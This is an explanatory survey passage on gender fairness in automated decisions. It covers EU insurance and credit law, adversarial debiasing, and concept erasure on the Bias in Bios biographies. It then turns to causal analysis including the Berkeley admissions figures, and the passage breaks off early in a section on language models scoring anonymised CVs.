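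EU insurance law is more permissive of the averaging formula. The directive behind *Test-Achats* requires only that the use of sex "shall not result in differences in individuals' premiums and benefits". An averaged price appears to comply because it is the same for a man and a woman with the same record, while a price based on each person's own gender would not. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *Insurance Pricing*, interpret the law more broadly, as forbidding insurers to price by sex either directly or indirectly.

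The law on credit in Europe is less clear. Kelley and colleagues interpret the EU rules as allowing lenders to collect gender data but not to use gender as a feature when training models for individual decisions. Under that interpretation, even the averaging formula could be unlawful.

Data protection law is less of an obstacle to using data on gender than data on ethnicity or health. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity and health but not gender. A company still needs a legal basis for collecting data on gender and may keep only what it needs for a stated purpose.

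The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process special categories of personal data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. A company normally does not need this exception to use gender, but would need it to check how its model treats women of different ethnic groups. The exception does not permit a company to discriminate in its decisions.

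Technical methods can reduce the amount of gender data a company needs. Lindholm and colleagues designed a neural network that learns from customers whether or not their gender is known. It predicts a price for each gender and, during training, also predicts the missing genders. On artificial data with many missing values, they found it much more accurate than a network trained only on complete records. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) addresses insurers that have only a privacy-protected version of a sensitive attribute such as gender.

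Organisational safeguards matter too, because a company that holds gender data could misuse them. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) lists several, including having a separate team oversee the data, reviewing each proposed use, and letting people choose whether to share their information.

Kelley and colleagues want the law to let companies collect protected attributes, at least to measure discrimination, in exchange for more accountability. In Ivey Business School's *An Interview with Stephanie Kelley*, Kelley says that Singapore's monetary authority has incorporated the findings into its guidelines on AI ethics. The options Prince and Schwarcz discuss include making such collection mandatory and requiring models that isolate the predictive power of non-suspect variables. Lenders could meet the second requirement with the averaging formula, but a rule requiring that formula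 would also prevent them from using gender to correct their estimates of women's risk.

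## Adversarial debiasing and erasing gender from representations

The averaging formula changes a model's predictions, but in a neural network a company can also intervene earlier. The network first turns an input such as a CV into a list of numbers, called a representation, and then makes its prediction from those numbers. If nothing in the representation distinguished women from men, no prediction based on it could depend on gender. Adversarial debiasing trains the network to keep gender out of its representations while it learns its task, whereas erasure removes gender from the representations that an already trained network produces.

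### Online biographies as a common test

Many of these experiments use the *Bias in Bios* dataset (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), which contains 397,340 short biographies collected from the web. They cover people in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. Each biography opens by stating the person's occupation. The researchers removed that sentence, trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest, and inferred each person's gender from the pronouns.

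For each occupation, they compared the shares of women and men whom a classifier correctly identified. A word-based classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons but 11.6% of those it recognised, so a recruiter who used it to find surgeons would see a smaller share of women than the field actually has. Across occupations, the higher the share of women, the better the classifier tended to recognise women relative to men, with a correlation of 0.85.

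De-Arteaga and colleagues then deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr". Accuracy stayed about the same and the gaps shrank, but the correlation fell only to 0.74. A neural network still predicted gender correctly 68.2% of the time in a test with equal numbers of women and men from each occupation. The words it relied on most were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". An occupation classifier trained without names and pronouns also gave "women" more weight than one trained with them, which suggests that the word substituted for the missing pronouns.

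### The adversarial game

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, train two models against each other. The predictor learns the task, such as predicting who has a high income. The adversary learns to predict gender from the predictor's output. Each training step updates the adversary's weights to predict gender better, and the predictor's weights to do the task well and make the adversary do worse.

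Each model has a loss, a number that measures its errors. The gradient of a loss, written ∇, is the direction in which a small change to the predictor's weights would increase that loss fastest. The predictor moves in the opposite direction to this expression:

∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α∇L_A

L_P is the predictor's loss and L_A is the adversary's.

- **∇L_P** is the ordinary training term. Moving against it makes the predictor better at its task.
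- **The projection** is the part of the first term that lies along the adversary's gradient. Subtracting it stops improvements on the task from also helping the adversary. If rugby predicts hiring, for example, ordinary training would increase the weight on rugby and make gender easier to infer from the score.
- **α∇L_A** pushes the predictor towards weights that increase the adversary's loss. The company sets α, which controls how hard it pushes.

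The information the adversary receives determines which kind of fairness the game enforces.

| The adversary receives | Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction | Demographic (or statistical) parity | Predictions have the same distribution for women and men |
| The prediction and the true label | Equality of odds | Error rates are the same for women and men |
| The prediction, only for people with one particular label | Equality of opportunity | Women and men with that label are equally likely to get the right prediction |

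Equality of odds offers little protection against biased labels, because a model that reproduced every past hiring decision exactly would satisfy it.

The predictor usually receives gender as an input, and it may use gender to cancel out a proxy. In an artificial example, Zhang and colleagues gave a model a person's group (0 or 1) and a measurement that was one unit higher on average in group 1. Ordinary training gave both inputs a weight of about 0.7. Training with an adversary that enforced demographic parity gave the measurement a weight of 0.6 and the group a weight of −0.6, so the model subtracted group 1's average advantage. The averaging formula would have kept the measurement and the resulting gap. A company that is not allowed to use gender in its decisions could not use this correction either.

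Zhang and colleagues also tried to enforce equality of odds in a model that used the Adult census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low earners predicted to be high earners | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| High earners predicted to be low earners | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

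The error rates became almost equal, but the model correctly identified only two more of the 590 high-earning women, 327 instead of 325. The gap closed mainly because the model misclassified 222 more high-earning men. If a bank lent to everyone with a predicted high income, it would lend to 193 more low-earning women. It would still approve 22% of the men and 12% of the women, because equality of odds allows approval rates to differ when the share of high earners in the labels differs.

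The researchers proved that the game enforces the chosen criterion if training converges, the adversary is optimal, and the prediction gives it no advantage. They acknowledge that part of the proof requires loss functions with a shape that neural networks usually lack. They call the method "often touchy", and in practice training often ended closer to demographic parity than to equality of odds until they increased α gradually.

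### Why an adversary at chance proves little

An adversary can also take the model's internal representation as input instead of its final prediction. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tested this on tweets. A network predicted whether a tweet mentioned another user, while an adversary tried to predict the author's gender from the network's representation. The researchers balanced the data so that gender did not help predict mentions.

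Without an adversary, a classifier could correctly predict gender from the representations 60.1% of the time. With one, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance, but the representations still revealed gender. Elazar and Goldberg showed this by freezing the network and training a new classifier, which they call an attacker, on its representations. The attacker had the same design as the adversary and used the same data, but it predicted gender correctly 58.5% of the time, only 1.6 percentage points less than without adversarial training. Attackers also recovered age (57.3%) and race (up to 63.1%).

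As an extreme example, suppose one number in the representation is +1 for men and −1 for women. The adversary learns that +1 means "man", so the network reverses the signs. The adversary is now wrong about everyone, and once it relearns the rule, the network reverses the signs again. Over many rounds, the adversary may be right only half the time on average, even though the number always identifies gender perfectly. Once the network stops changing, a new classifier can learn the rule at once.

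As in an audit of the original features, a classifier's failure shows only that this classifier, with this training, did not find the information.

Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, a heavier penalty and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries reduced the attacker's accuracy on gender to 54.1%, but no setting worked best for every attribute, and with ten adversaries the network could not learn its task. In a harder test, where race correlated with the task, larger adversaries increased the leakage of race. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports that a separate classifier could still recover attributes after adversarial training, although stronger adversaries usually reduced that classifier's accuracy.

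Being able to recover gender from a representation does not prove that the model's decisions depend on it, because the final layer may give that information no weight. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) found small gaps in error rates between groups on chest X-rays even where demographic information was easy to recover. The risk is greater when a company reuses the representation for another task, because the new model may use the gender information even if the old one did not.

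### Gender in "debiased" word vectors

Word embeddings, or word vectors, give words with similar uses similar lists of numbers. Subtracting the vector for "she" from the vector for "he" gives a gender direction. An influential method from 2016 removed this direction from words that should be neutral, such as "nurse". A later method trained new vectors that concentrated gender in one number, which users could delete.

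Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that both methods mostly hid the bias. They took the 500 words with the strongest male associations in the original vectors and the 500 with the strongest female ones, and used an algorithm to sort the debiased vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the original associations for 92.5% of the words under the first method and 85.6% under the second. A classifier trained on 1,000 strongly gendered words predicted the associations of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy under the first method and 96.5% under the second.

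Removing one direction barely changes the distances between most words. "Nurse" may no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". This is another example of redundant encoding. The experiment examined word associations, so it does not show how well the vectors would reveal an applicant's gender. But a CV classifier that learned to mark down one stereotypically female word could still penalise the words close to it.

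### Linear erasure

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, remove many directions and let the data determine which ones. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the representation.
2. Remove everything that this classifier used. If w is its list of weights and x is a representation, replace x with x − w(w·x)/(w·w). The classifier then gives everyone the same score.
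3. Train a new linear classifier on what remains, and repeat until none does better than always guessing the more common gender.

On word vectors, removing ten directions found this way reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 54.4%. Removing ten that people had chosen, such as "he" minus "she" and "father" minus "mother", reduced it only to 80.7%. After 35 rounds, the linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network could still recover the words' gender associations 85.0% of the time.

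Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found a way to do this in a single step. They proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if, and only if, the average representation is the same for women and men. One half of the proof uses the fact that a linear score is a weighted sum, so a group's average score is the same weighted sum of its average representation. If women and men have the same average representation, they therefore have the same average score, whatever the weights.

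LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the representations as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

E[X] is the average of everyone's representations. W rescales the numbers so they are uncorrelated and vary equally, P keeps only the part along the direction that separates the average man from the average woman, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result from x. For two genders, LEACE removes one direction, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 rounds on representations from BERT, an older language model.

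The guarantee does not cover combinations of features. LEACE would leave the title code and office number from the earlier example unchanged, because each has the same average for women and men. Women and men with equal average scores may still exceed a cut-off at different rates, because one group's scores may be more spread out. The averages are exactly equal only in the data used to fit the formula, so some linear information may remain for new applicants.

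Both teams tested their methods on the biographies. The gap in the table is a type of average, across all occupations, of the difference between the share of women and the share of men whose occupation the classifier identified correctly.

| Method and representation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative projection, word counts | 78.2% | 80.1% | 0.203 | 0.124 |
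| Iterative projection, word vectors | 78.1% | 73.0% | 0.184 | 0.089 |
| Iterative projection, BERT | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |
| LEACE, BERT | 79.3% | 77.3% | 0.198 | 0.084 |
| LEACE, BERT, classifier refitted | 79.3% | 78.1% | 0.198 | 0.158 |

Linear erasure roughly halved the gap in most of these tests, even though names and pronouns remained in the biographies. But in the last row, where Belrose and colleagues refitted the occupation classifier to the erased representations, its accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points and most of the gap returned. One likely reason is that LEACE equalises the average representations of women and men across all occupations together, so female and male nurses, for example, can still have different averages. Ravfogel and colleagues tried to avoid this by training each gender classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen occupation.

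### Non-linear erasure in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods try to remove gender information that non-linear classifiers can use. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) transform the representations so that those of women and men have similar distributions, not just similar averages. On the biographies, a classifier using one version of the transformed representations predicted gender correctly 64.1% of the time and occupation 70.2% of the time. A stronger version lowered accuracy on gender by 7.3 points, to 56.8%, and on occupation by only 1.7 points, to 68.5%. Lowering accuracy on gender by a further 2.8 points, to 54.0%, lowered accuracy on occupation by 14.3 points, to 54.2%.

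Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, compared several earlier methods on the biographies. Even after the best of these was applied, gender could still be predicted 8 percentage points better than chance from BERT's ordinary representations, and 14 points better when BERT had first been fine-tuned to predict occupations.

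Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, minimises a measure of statistical dependence that is zero only when the representation and gender are completely independent. It works in rounds, each removing some information about gender and then reorganising the rest so that information about the task is easier to preserve. After this, several kinds of non-linear attacker could predict gender only about as well as chance. The method also reduced accuracy on occupations, but much less with representations from a newer DeepSeek model when it also had the occupation labels. They conclude that part of this loss comes from how a particular language model mixes gender with occupation, not from an unavoidable link between the two.

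*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) reports an even better balance on the biographies without using occupation labels. An encoder produces a new representation, and a decoder reconstructs the original from this representation plus the person's gender. A penalty discourages dependence between the new representation and gender. Because the decoder receives gender separately, the encoder can leave it out and keep everything else.

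They proved that perfect reconstruction and complete independence would together protect against every classifier and preserve all other information. But training may not achieve either, and the proof assumes that the rest of the content is independent of gender. Biographies violate that assumption because occupation is a clue to gender. In a simulation, small violations caused only small losses.

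A method may also succeed on one dataset and fail on another. In the chest X-ray study, Saillenfest and Lemberger's method failed the test for hidden demographic information in all three settings, and a group of adversaries passed in only one. Non-linear classifiers found information that linear ones missed. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can protect against every non-linear classifier without damaging the representation, unless somebody knows in detail how the data arose. In principle, a representation could contain gender in encrypted form, which would be equally hard to find and to remove.

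### When gender and the task are correlated

Erasing gender also removes information about the task when the two are correlated. Ravfogel and colleagues demonstrated this by erasing race from representations of tweets used to classify sentiment. When each racial group wrote half of the positive tweets and half of the negative ones, iterative projection reduced accuracy from 76% to 75%. When one group wrote 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%.

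He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that linear methods cannot avoid this conflict. For example, if 80 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women are surgeons and the rest are nurses, a classifier that scores every surgeon 1 and every nurse 0 gives men an average of 0.8 and women 0.2. The scores add no information about gender beyond what occupation already provides, but linear erasure still requires the averages to be equal.

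One way to meet this requirement is to give everyone the same score, which makes the classifier useless. If the representation contains other information about gender, the classifier can instead subtract 0.3 from every man's score and add 0.3 to every woman's.

| | Number of people | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeons | 80 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Female surgeons | 20 | 1 | 1.3 |
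| Male nurses | 20 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Female nurses | 80 | 0 | 0.3 |

Both averages are now 0.5, but the difference between male surgeons and female nurses, the two largest groups, has shrunk from 1 to 0.4. Real scores contain noise, so the classifier will now confuse these groups more often. The scores also reveal gender perfectly within each profession, which they did not before. In general, if gender and the task are correlated, a linear method that equalises the overall averages must either destroy the linear information about the task or leave information about gender among people with the same label.

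He and colleagues found this kind of leak in real images. In one hospital's chest X-rays, they tried to erase whether a patient had a chest tube, which is much more common among patients with a collapsed lung. After LEACE, an attacker did worse at detecting tubes than somebody who knew only the diagnosis, so a standard audit would have shown no excess leak. But the attacker could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. An auditor should therefore train fresh non-linear classifiers on new people and test them separately within each occupation or other task label.

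The researchers propose a version of LEACE that equalises the averages within each label instead of overall. In the example, it would leave the original scores of 1 and 0 unchanged. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy lost with LEACE, with a similar amount of leakage among patients with the same diagnosis. They have tested it only on images, and it does not protect against non-linear classifiers.

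This approach suits the biographies, where a person's occupation is a fact and the classifier only has to recognise it. It is less suitable when the label is a past hiring decision. Suppose the rugby players' applications also included a rating from the old employers that matched their decisions exactly. Among applicants with the same decision, the rating would contain no information about gender, so the method would leave it unchanged and preserve the employers' 20-point preference for men.

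## Causal analysis of the routes from gender to a decision

Erasure treats all information about gender alike, whether it comes from a pronoun or from ten years of work experience. Causal analysis starts by tracing how each feature came to be linked to gender, so that an employer or auditor can judge which links should be allowed to affect a decision.

### A career break as a causal graph

Suppose a hiring model scores applicants on their skill, S, and on the length of their career break in months, B:

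B = 2 + 10G + U

score = 60 + S − 0.5B

G is 1 for women and 0 for men. U is everything other than gender that affects the length of a person's break. The model receives S and B but not G.

The causal graph has arrows from gender and individual variation to the break, and from the break and skill to the score. It has no arrow from gender to skill, which amounts to claiming that gender does not affect skill.

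An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything that depends on it and leaves the rest unchanged. This is different from selecting people who already have that value. If U is rarely more than a few months from zero, almost everyone with a 14-month break is a woman. Setting every applicant's break to 14 months would not change the share of women among them.

A woman with a 14-month break loses 7 points. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, set out three steps for working out what her score would have been if G had been 0:

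1. Use her record to find her individual variation: U = 14 − 2 − 10 = 2.
2. Change G from 1 to 0.
3. Recalculate what depends on G. Her counterpart has a break of 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 months and loses 2 points.

Gender therefore costs her 5 points, although the model never received it. Kusner and colleagues call a model counterfactually fair if changing a person's gender in this way would never change the probability of any prediction:

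P(Ŷ(G←1) = y | X = x, G = g) = P(Ŷ(G←0) = y | X = x, G = g)

Ŷ(G←1) is the prediction after setting G to 1, and X stands for the person's actual features.

A model always meets this condition if it uses only variables that gender does not affect, which here are S and U. If U replaces B in the score, the woman and her counterpart each lose 1 point. But the employer has to know every applicant's gender to calculate U, which equals B − 2 − 10G. A man with a 14-month break has a U of 12 and would lose 6 points, while a woman with the same break has a U of 2 and would lose 1. Scoring the same break differently by gender raises the same legal problem as setting separate cut-off scores for women and men.

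An employer that cannot use gender has to drop the break from the score altogether. Kilbertus and colleagues found the same in a general linear example, where a model without access to the protected attribute could not remove only part of a feature's influence. The averaging formula would not help, because it removes differences between women and men with the same break, and the woman would still lose 7 points.

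Including gender in a regression is sometimes enough to recover U. If job performance depends on U but not on the ten extra months associated with being a woman, a linear regression on B and G will have weights that cancel those ten months. Kusner and colleagues proved this for an insurer whose customers' car colour reflects both aggressive driving and race. The result fails if the protected attribute also affects the outcome directly, for example through biased performance ratings, because the regression then uses the attribute itself to predict the outcome.

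They also tested their approach on 21,790 American law students. They assumed that race and sex affected the students' entrance test scores, earlier grades and first-year law grades. They predicted first-year grades using only what remained of the test scores and earlier grades after subtracting the estimated effects of race and sex. The typical error was 0.918, compared with 0.894 for a model that ignored race and sex. Changing a student's sex barely affected even the simpler model's predictions, because the estimated effects of sex on test scores and earlier grades were so small. This result depends on the causal graph they assumed and does not show that the graph is correct.

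### Whether the break is a proxy or a reason

Under Kilbertus and colleagues' definitions, the modeller has to label the break as either a proxy or a resolving variable. With the same graph and numbers, the 5 points count as discrimination if the break is a proxy and as acceptable if it is a resolving variable.

The label depends on whether lost experience is an acceptable reason for a lower score. An employer may argue that anyone who spends ten months away from work has ten months less practice. A critic may reply that women take longer breaks because others expect them to look after children, and that the employer is penalizing them for doing so.

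Evidence can settle how many of the 5 points are due to lost experience, but not whether those points should count against her. If each month away actually reduces performance by only 0.2 points, lost experience accounts for 2 of the 5 points, and the other 3 have no such justification.

People also disagree about how to treat variables that nobody has labelled as resolving variables or proxies. Kilbertus and colleagues describe a sceptical view, in which every route from gender to the prediction is suspect unless it passes through a resolving variable, and a benevolent view, in which every route is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy.

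Deleting a proxy may not remove its influence. Suppose each month of a career break reduces an applicant's recent training by two hours, and the model ignores the break but adds a quarter of a point for each hour of training. The applicant still loses half a point for each month of the break. The employer can correct this without knowing the applicant's gender by adding two hours to the training total for each month of the break, but this requires a good estimate of how much training each month removes. If gender also affects training in some other way, comparing the training of people with long and short breaks would mix that effect with the effect of the break.

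A path-specific effect is the effect of gender along some routes but not others. Suppose the model also deducts 3 points for belonging to a women's chess club, and the woman in the example belongs to one but her counterpart does not. The total effect of gender is then 8 points. An analyst who accepts the break as a reason for a lower score keeps it at 14 months and changes gender only along the route through club membership, which leaves an effect of 3 points. Kusner and colleagues' path-dependent version of counterfactual fairness requires this remaining effect to be zero.

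### The Berkeley admissions figures

The standard example of this choice between routes is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) reports that the university admitted 44.2% of the 8,442 men who applied and 34.6% of the 4,321 women. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the counts for the six largest departments.

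| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 512 of 825 (62%) | 89 of 108 (82%) |
| B | 353 of 560 (63%) | 17 of 25 (68%) |
| C | 120 of 325 (37%) | 202 of 593 (34%) |
| D | 138 of 417 (33%) | 131 of 375 (35%) |
| E | 53 of 191 (28%) | 94 of 393 (24%) |
| F | 22 of 373 (6%) | 24 of 341 (7%) |
| All six | 1,198 of 2,691 (45%) | 557 of 1,835 (30%) |

Women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six departments, but their overall rate was 14 percentage points lower. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Half the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants.

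In a causal graph, sex can affect admission directly or through the choice of department. The natural direct effect measures what would happen if the women had applied to the same departments but the departments had treated them as men:

Σ [P(admitted | d, man) − P(admitted | d, woman)] × P(d | woman)

The sum runs over the departments, d. If each of the six departments had admitted women at its rate for men, they would have admitted 555 women in total instead of 557, so the direct effect is almost zero.

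Bhadane and colleagues warn that such a sum can be zero even when some departments favour men and others favour women. Compared with admission at the men's rates, women gained 22 places in department A and lost 32 in C and E, although the gaps in C and E are small enough to be chance. The direct effect also depends on whether the analyst keeps the men's or the women's choice of departments. If the men had applied where they did but the departments had admitted them at the women's rates, 1,389 would have got in instead of 1,198, a direct effect of 7 percentage points that comes mostly from department A.

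This analysis does not settle whether department choice is an acceptable reason for the gap. The statistician Peter Bickel and his colleagues, who first analysed the full data, found no pattern of discrimination by the admissions committees and attributed the overall gap to biases in society. A critic could accept every figure in the table and still ask why the university offered so few places in the subjects that women chose.

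### Hidden common causes

The table also does not rule out discrimination by the committees. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that the women who applied to engineering in 1973 may have been better qualified than the men. Suppose 80% of the women who apply to a department have strong records, compared with 50% of the men. The department admits 70% of the men with strong records and 30% of the other men, but only 60% and 10% of the corresponding groups of women. It admits half of each sex, although it treats women worse than men with similar records.

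The strength of an applicant's record is a hidden common cause, because it affects both where they apply and whether they get in. The statistician William Kruskal made this objection to Bickel's analysis in the 1970s. Bhadane and colleagues found no later discussion of Berkeley that dealt with it, so they developed a test that allows for any hidden common cause of department and admission.

For each department, the test adds two percentages. The first is the percentage of all men who applied there and were admitted, or the same percentage for women if that is higher. The second is the percentage who applied there and were rejected, again using whichever sex has the higher figure. If sex has no direct effect on admission, the sum cannot exceed 100%, because the same person's application to a department cannot both succeed and fail. The highest sum among the six large departments is only 32%,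 so the figures are compatible with no direct discrimination, but also with a process that discriminates.

Analysts can instead use sensitivity analysis, which assumes that a hidden cause has a certain strength and checks whether the conclusion still holds. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) reports that the conclusion held in a setting where sex affected the outcome directly, with the lower bound on the estimated harm staying at or above 0.172 for every strength tested. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) finds that results often vary with the assumptions and warns that unrealistic assumptions give a false sense of security. It recommends starting with as few assumptions as possible.

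### Why data alone cannot supply the graph

Ten variables can form about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ causal graphs. Causal discovery algorithms narrow them down, often by checking which variables become independent once others are known. Several graphs usually remain. For example, if A affects B and B affects C, the data show the same pattern of independence as they would if B affected both A and C.

Kilbertus and colleagues proved that statistics calculated from the data cannot always show whether a predictor is fair. They constructed two artificial worlds with identical data on gender, two features and the outcome. In the first world, gender affects a feature that determines the chance of the outcome, while in the second, gender affects the outcome directly. The best possible predictor gives the same scores in both worlds. If the modeller accepts that feature as a resolving variable, the predictor is fair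 in the first world but discriminates in the second.

However, analysts can also use knowledge from outside the data. A career break at 30 cannot affect the sex on a person's birth certificate, so they can rule out the many causal graphs in which it does. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes expert knowledge as essential for this reason, but notes that experts may disagree.

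### How far conclusions change with the graph

Different causal discovery algorithms can produce different graphs from the same data. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran three of them on the Adult census data. One found a direct route from sex to salary and several indirect ones, including routes through marital status and working hours. Another produced a much sparser graph but kept the direct route. The third, which allows for hidden common causes, could not establish the direction of any complete route from sex to salary. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) reports that three algorithms often failed to produce a single definite graph from the same dataset.

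Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, audited gender-blind models that predicted income from the Adult data. They generated many plausible causal graphs and used each to calculate how often a prediction would change if the person's sex were different. When they put no restrictions on the graphs, the results suggested no discrimination but were very uncertain. After ruling out graphs in which variables such as education or occupation affected a person's sex, age, race or native country, they found with high confidence that the models were unfair to women.

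This is the most useful of the three results because an assumption that hardly anyone would dispute was enough to change the conclusion. The individual arrows found by the discovery algorithm became less certain, but the remaining graphs led to more similar conclusions about the models. Those conclusions still depended on assuming linear relationships and no hidden common causes.

More contentious assumptions can also change the result. In an artificial dataset, Valério and colleagues measured the share of rejected people in one group whom a model would have accepted if they had belonged to the other. For one type of model, the share averaged 21% with no restrictions (95% interval 0% to 68%). It rose to 60% (50% to 71%) when they required group membership to come before the other features. Forbidding an arrow from the group to one particular feature instead reduced it to 0.3%, so an auditor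 who wanted a reassuring answer could get one by leaving out a single arrow.

*Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) compared an expert's causal graph with learned ones for 299 patients with heart failure. The algorithms found only 6 to 10 of the 27 links the expert had drawn. The estimated direct effect of gender on death was −6.9% with the expert's graph and +3.2% with a learned one, and the indirect effect changed from −4.5% to +5.0%. However, the direct effects were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the standard deviations under the expert's graph exceeded 39%. With so few patients, the study mainly shows that the estimates were too noisy to use. The expert's graph was also an imperfect standard, since it came from one person and the medical literature, and contained loops that these algorithms do not allow.

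One response is to build a model that is fair under every causal graph the analyst considers possible. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) does this by grouping variables into clusters, which are easier to put in causal order than single variables. It then penalises the largest effect the protected attribute could have, given what is known of the graph. This gives more protection than relying on one graph, but guarding against the worst case can make the model less accurate.

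### Whether sex is separate from its effects

The calculation for the woman with the 14-month break assumes that her counterpart is the same person with only her sex changed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that sex is not a single thing that can change on its own. They dispute modularity, the assumption that any one arrow in a causal graph can be changed without changing the other arrows or what the variables mean.

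They compare sex to religion. Nobody would estimate the effect of being Catholic while holding constant belief in the resurrection and attendance at Sunday Mass, because these are part of what Catholicism is. Similarly, they argue, the fact that more men than women apply to study mathematics is part of what sex means in our society. The same could be said of the expectation that women will interrupt their careers to look after children. If so, it would be wrong to draw longer career breaks in the graph as a separate effect of being a woman.

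An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps unkind, but earlobes have no wider effect on how people live or how others treat them. Rejecting women is a different kind of wrong because sex affects so much else, including careers and choice of subject. An analyst who isolates the direct effect of sex sets these "indirect effects" aside. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that doing so removes what makes the direct effect discriminatory.

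Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They regard a change of sex or race as shorthand for many more specific changes, some of which researchers can make in practice, for example by randomising the names on job applications. Kilbertus and colleagues likewise prefer to intervene on proxies, such as names, because nobody can run an experiment that assigns people a gender.

These replies work well for questions about how a model or recruiter responds to a cue. The hiring model deducts half a point for each month of a break, which anyone with access to the model can confirm by editing a CV. The replies are less convincing for the claim that this woman would have had a 4-month break if she had been a man, because so much else in her life might have been different. The 10 in the equation may then be only an average difference between women and men.

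Hu and Kohler-Hausmann still want to use models, and propose diagrams of what makes up a social category as a basis for debating which treatment of it is wrong. But they do not explain how to use such a diagram to test whether a particular employer has discriminated.

### What a graph contributes without a number

Drawing the graph separates factual disagreements from moral ones, even when an analyst cannot estimate an effect reliably. In the career-break example, people may disagree about whether time away reduces performance, which an employer can test among men alone, as it can for part-time work. They may also disagree about whether an employer should penalise a real loss of experience, which more data will not settle.

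A causal graph also shows what data a remedy needs. Replacing the break with U requires knowing each applicant's gender, while correcting the training hours requires only the length of the break. If applicants' unrecorded ability affects both the department they choose and their chance of admission, comparing women and men within departments will not isolate discrimination.

Zanna and colleagues suggest recording this information on a "Causal Card" that accompanies any claim about fairness. The card lists the graphs considered, the main assumptions and omissions, and whether the finding is stable, sensitive to assumptions or unresolved. This would make it harder for "we found no route from sex to salary with this method" to be reported to a manager as "sex does not affect salary".

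The card also records what the organisation decided. Zanna and colleagues argue that uncertainty about serious discrimination can justify precaution. For example, an employer that does not yet know whether breaks reduce performance could remove the half-point penalty while it collects evidence.

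## Language models that screen anonymised CVs

A causal graph needs named variables, such as the length of a career break, but a plain-text CV has none. An employer can give the whole CV to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, with a job description and an instruction to score the applicant from 1 to 100. An auditor then has no list of variables to inspect, and almost any phrase could affect the score.

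A language model can acquire bias before any employer uses it, whereas the model in the rugby example learned from past hiring decisions to prefer players. The language model is trained on a vast amount of text, from which it may learn to associate baking with women and building computers with men. These associations can affect its scores even if the employer gives it no biased decisions to copy. The multiplication rule does not help here, because there may be no gap in the labels to multiply. Tschantz's test for substitution requires retraining the model with gender included, which an outside auditor cannot do with a commercial model. But the auditor can edit a CV, submit it again and compare the scores, thousands of times if necessary.

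### Hobbies and activities on 4,100 CVs

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) built such a test from 100 job descriptions in Singapore. A language model wrote one CV for each job and gave each invented applicant a small weakness, such as a missing skill, so that later changes could raise the score as well as lower it. The researchers then made 40 more versions of each CV by adding a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. These entries suggested a man or a woman from one of four ethnic groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian). For example, a man's CV might mention building custom PCs, and a woman's might mention baking pastries. None of the CVs stated a gender, and every version of a CV listed the same qualifications.

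The researchers first checked whether language models could infer gender from these entries. They measured success by the F1 score, which falls when a model misses members of a group or wrongly includes others. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing here would give about 0.5. The models they tested scored between 0.91 and 0.98 when given all four kinds of entry. The researchers then gave one of the models, Gemini 3 Flash, fewer entries.

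| Entries on the CV | F1 for gender |
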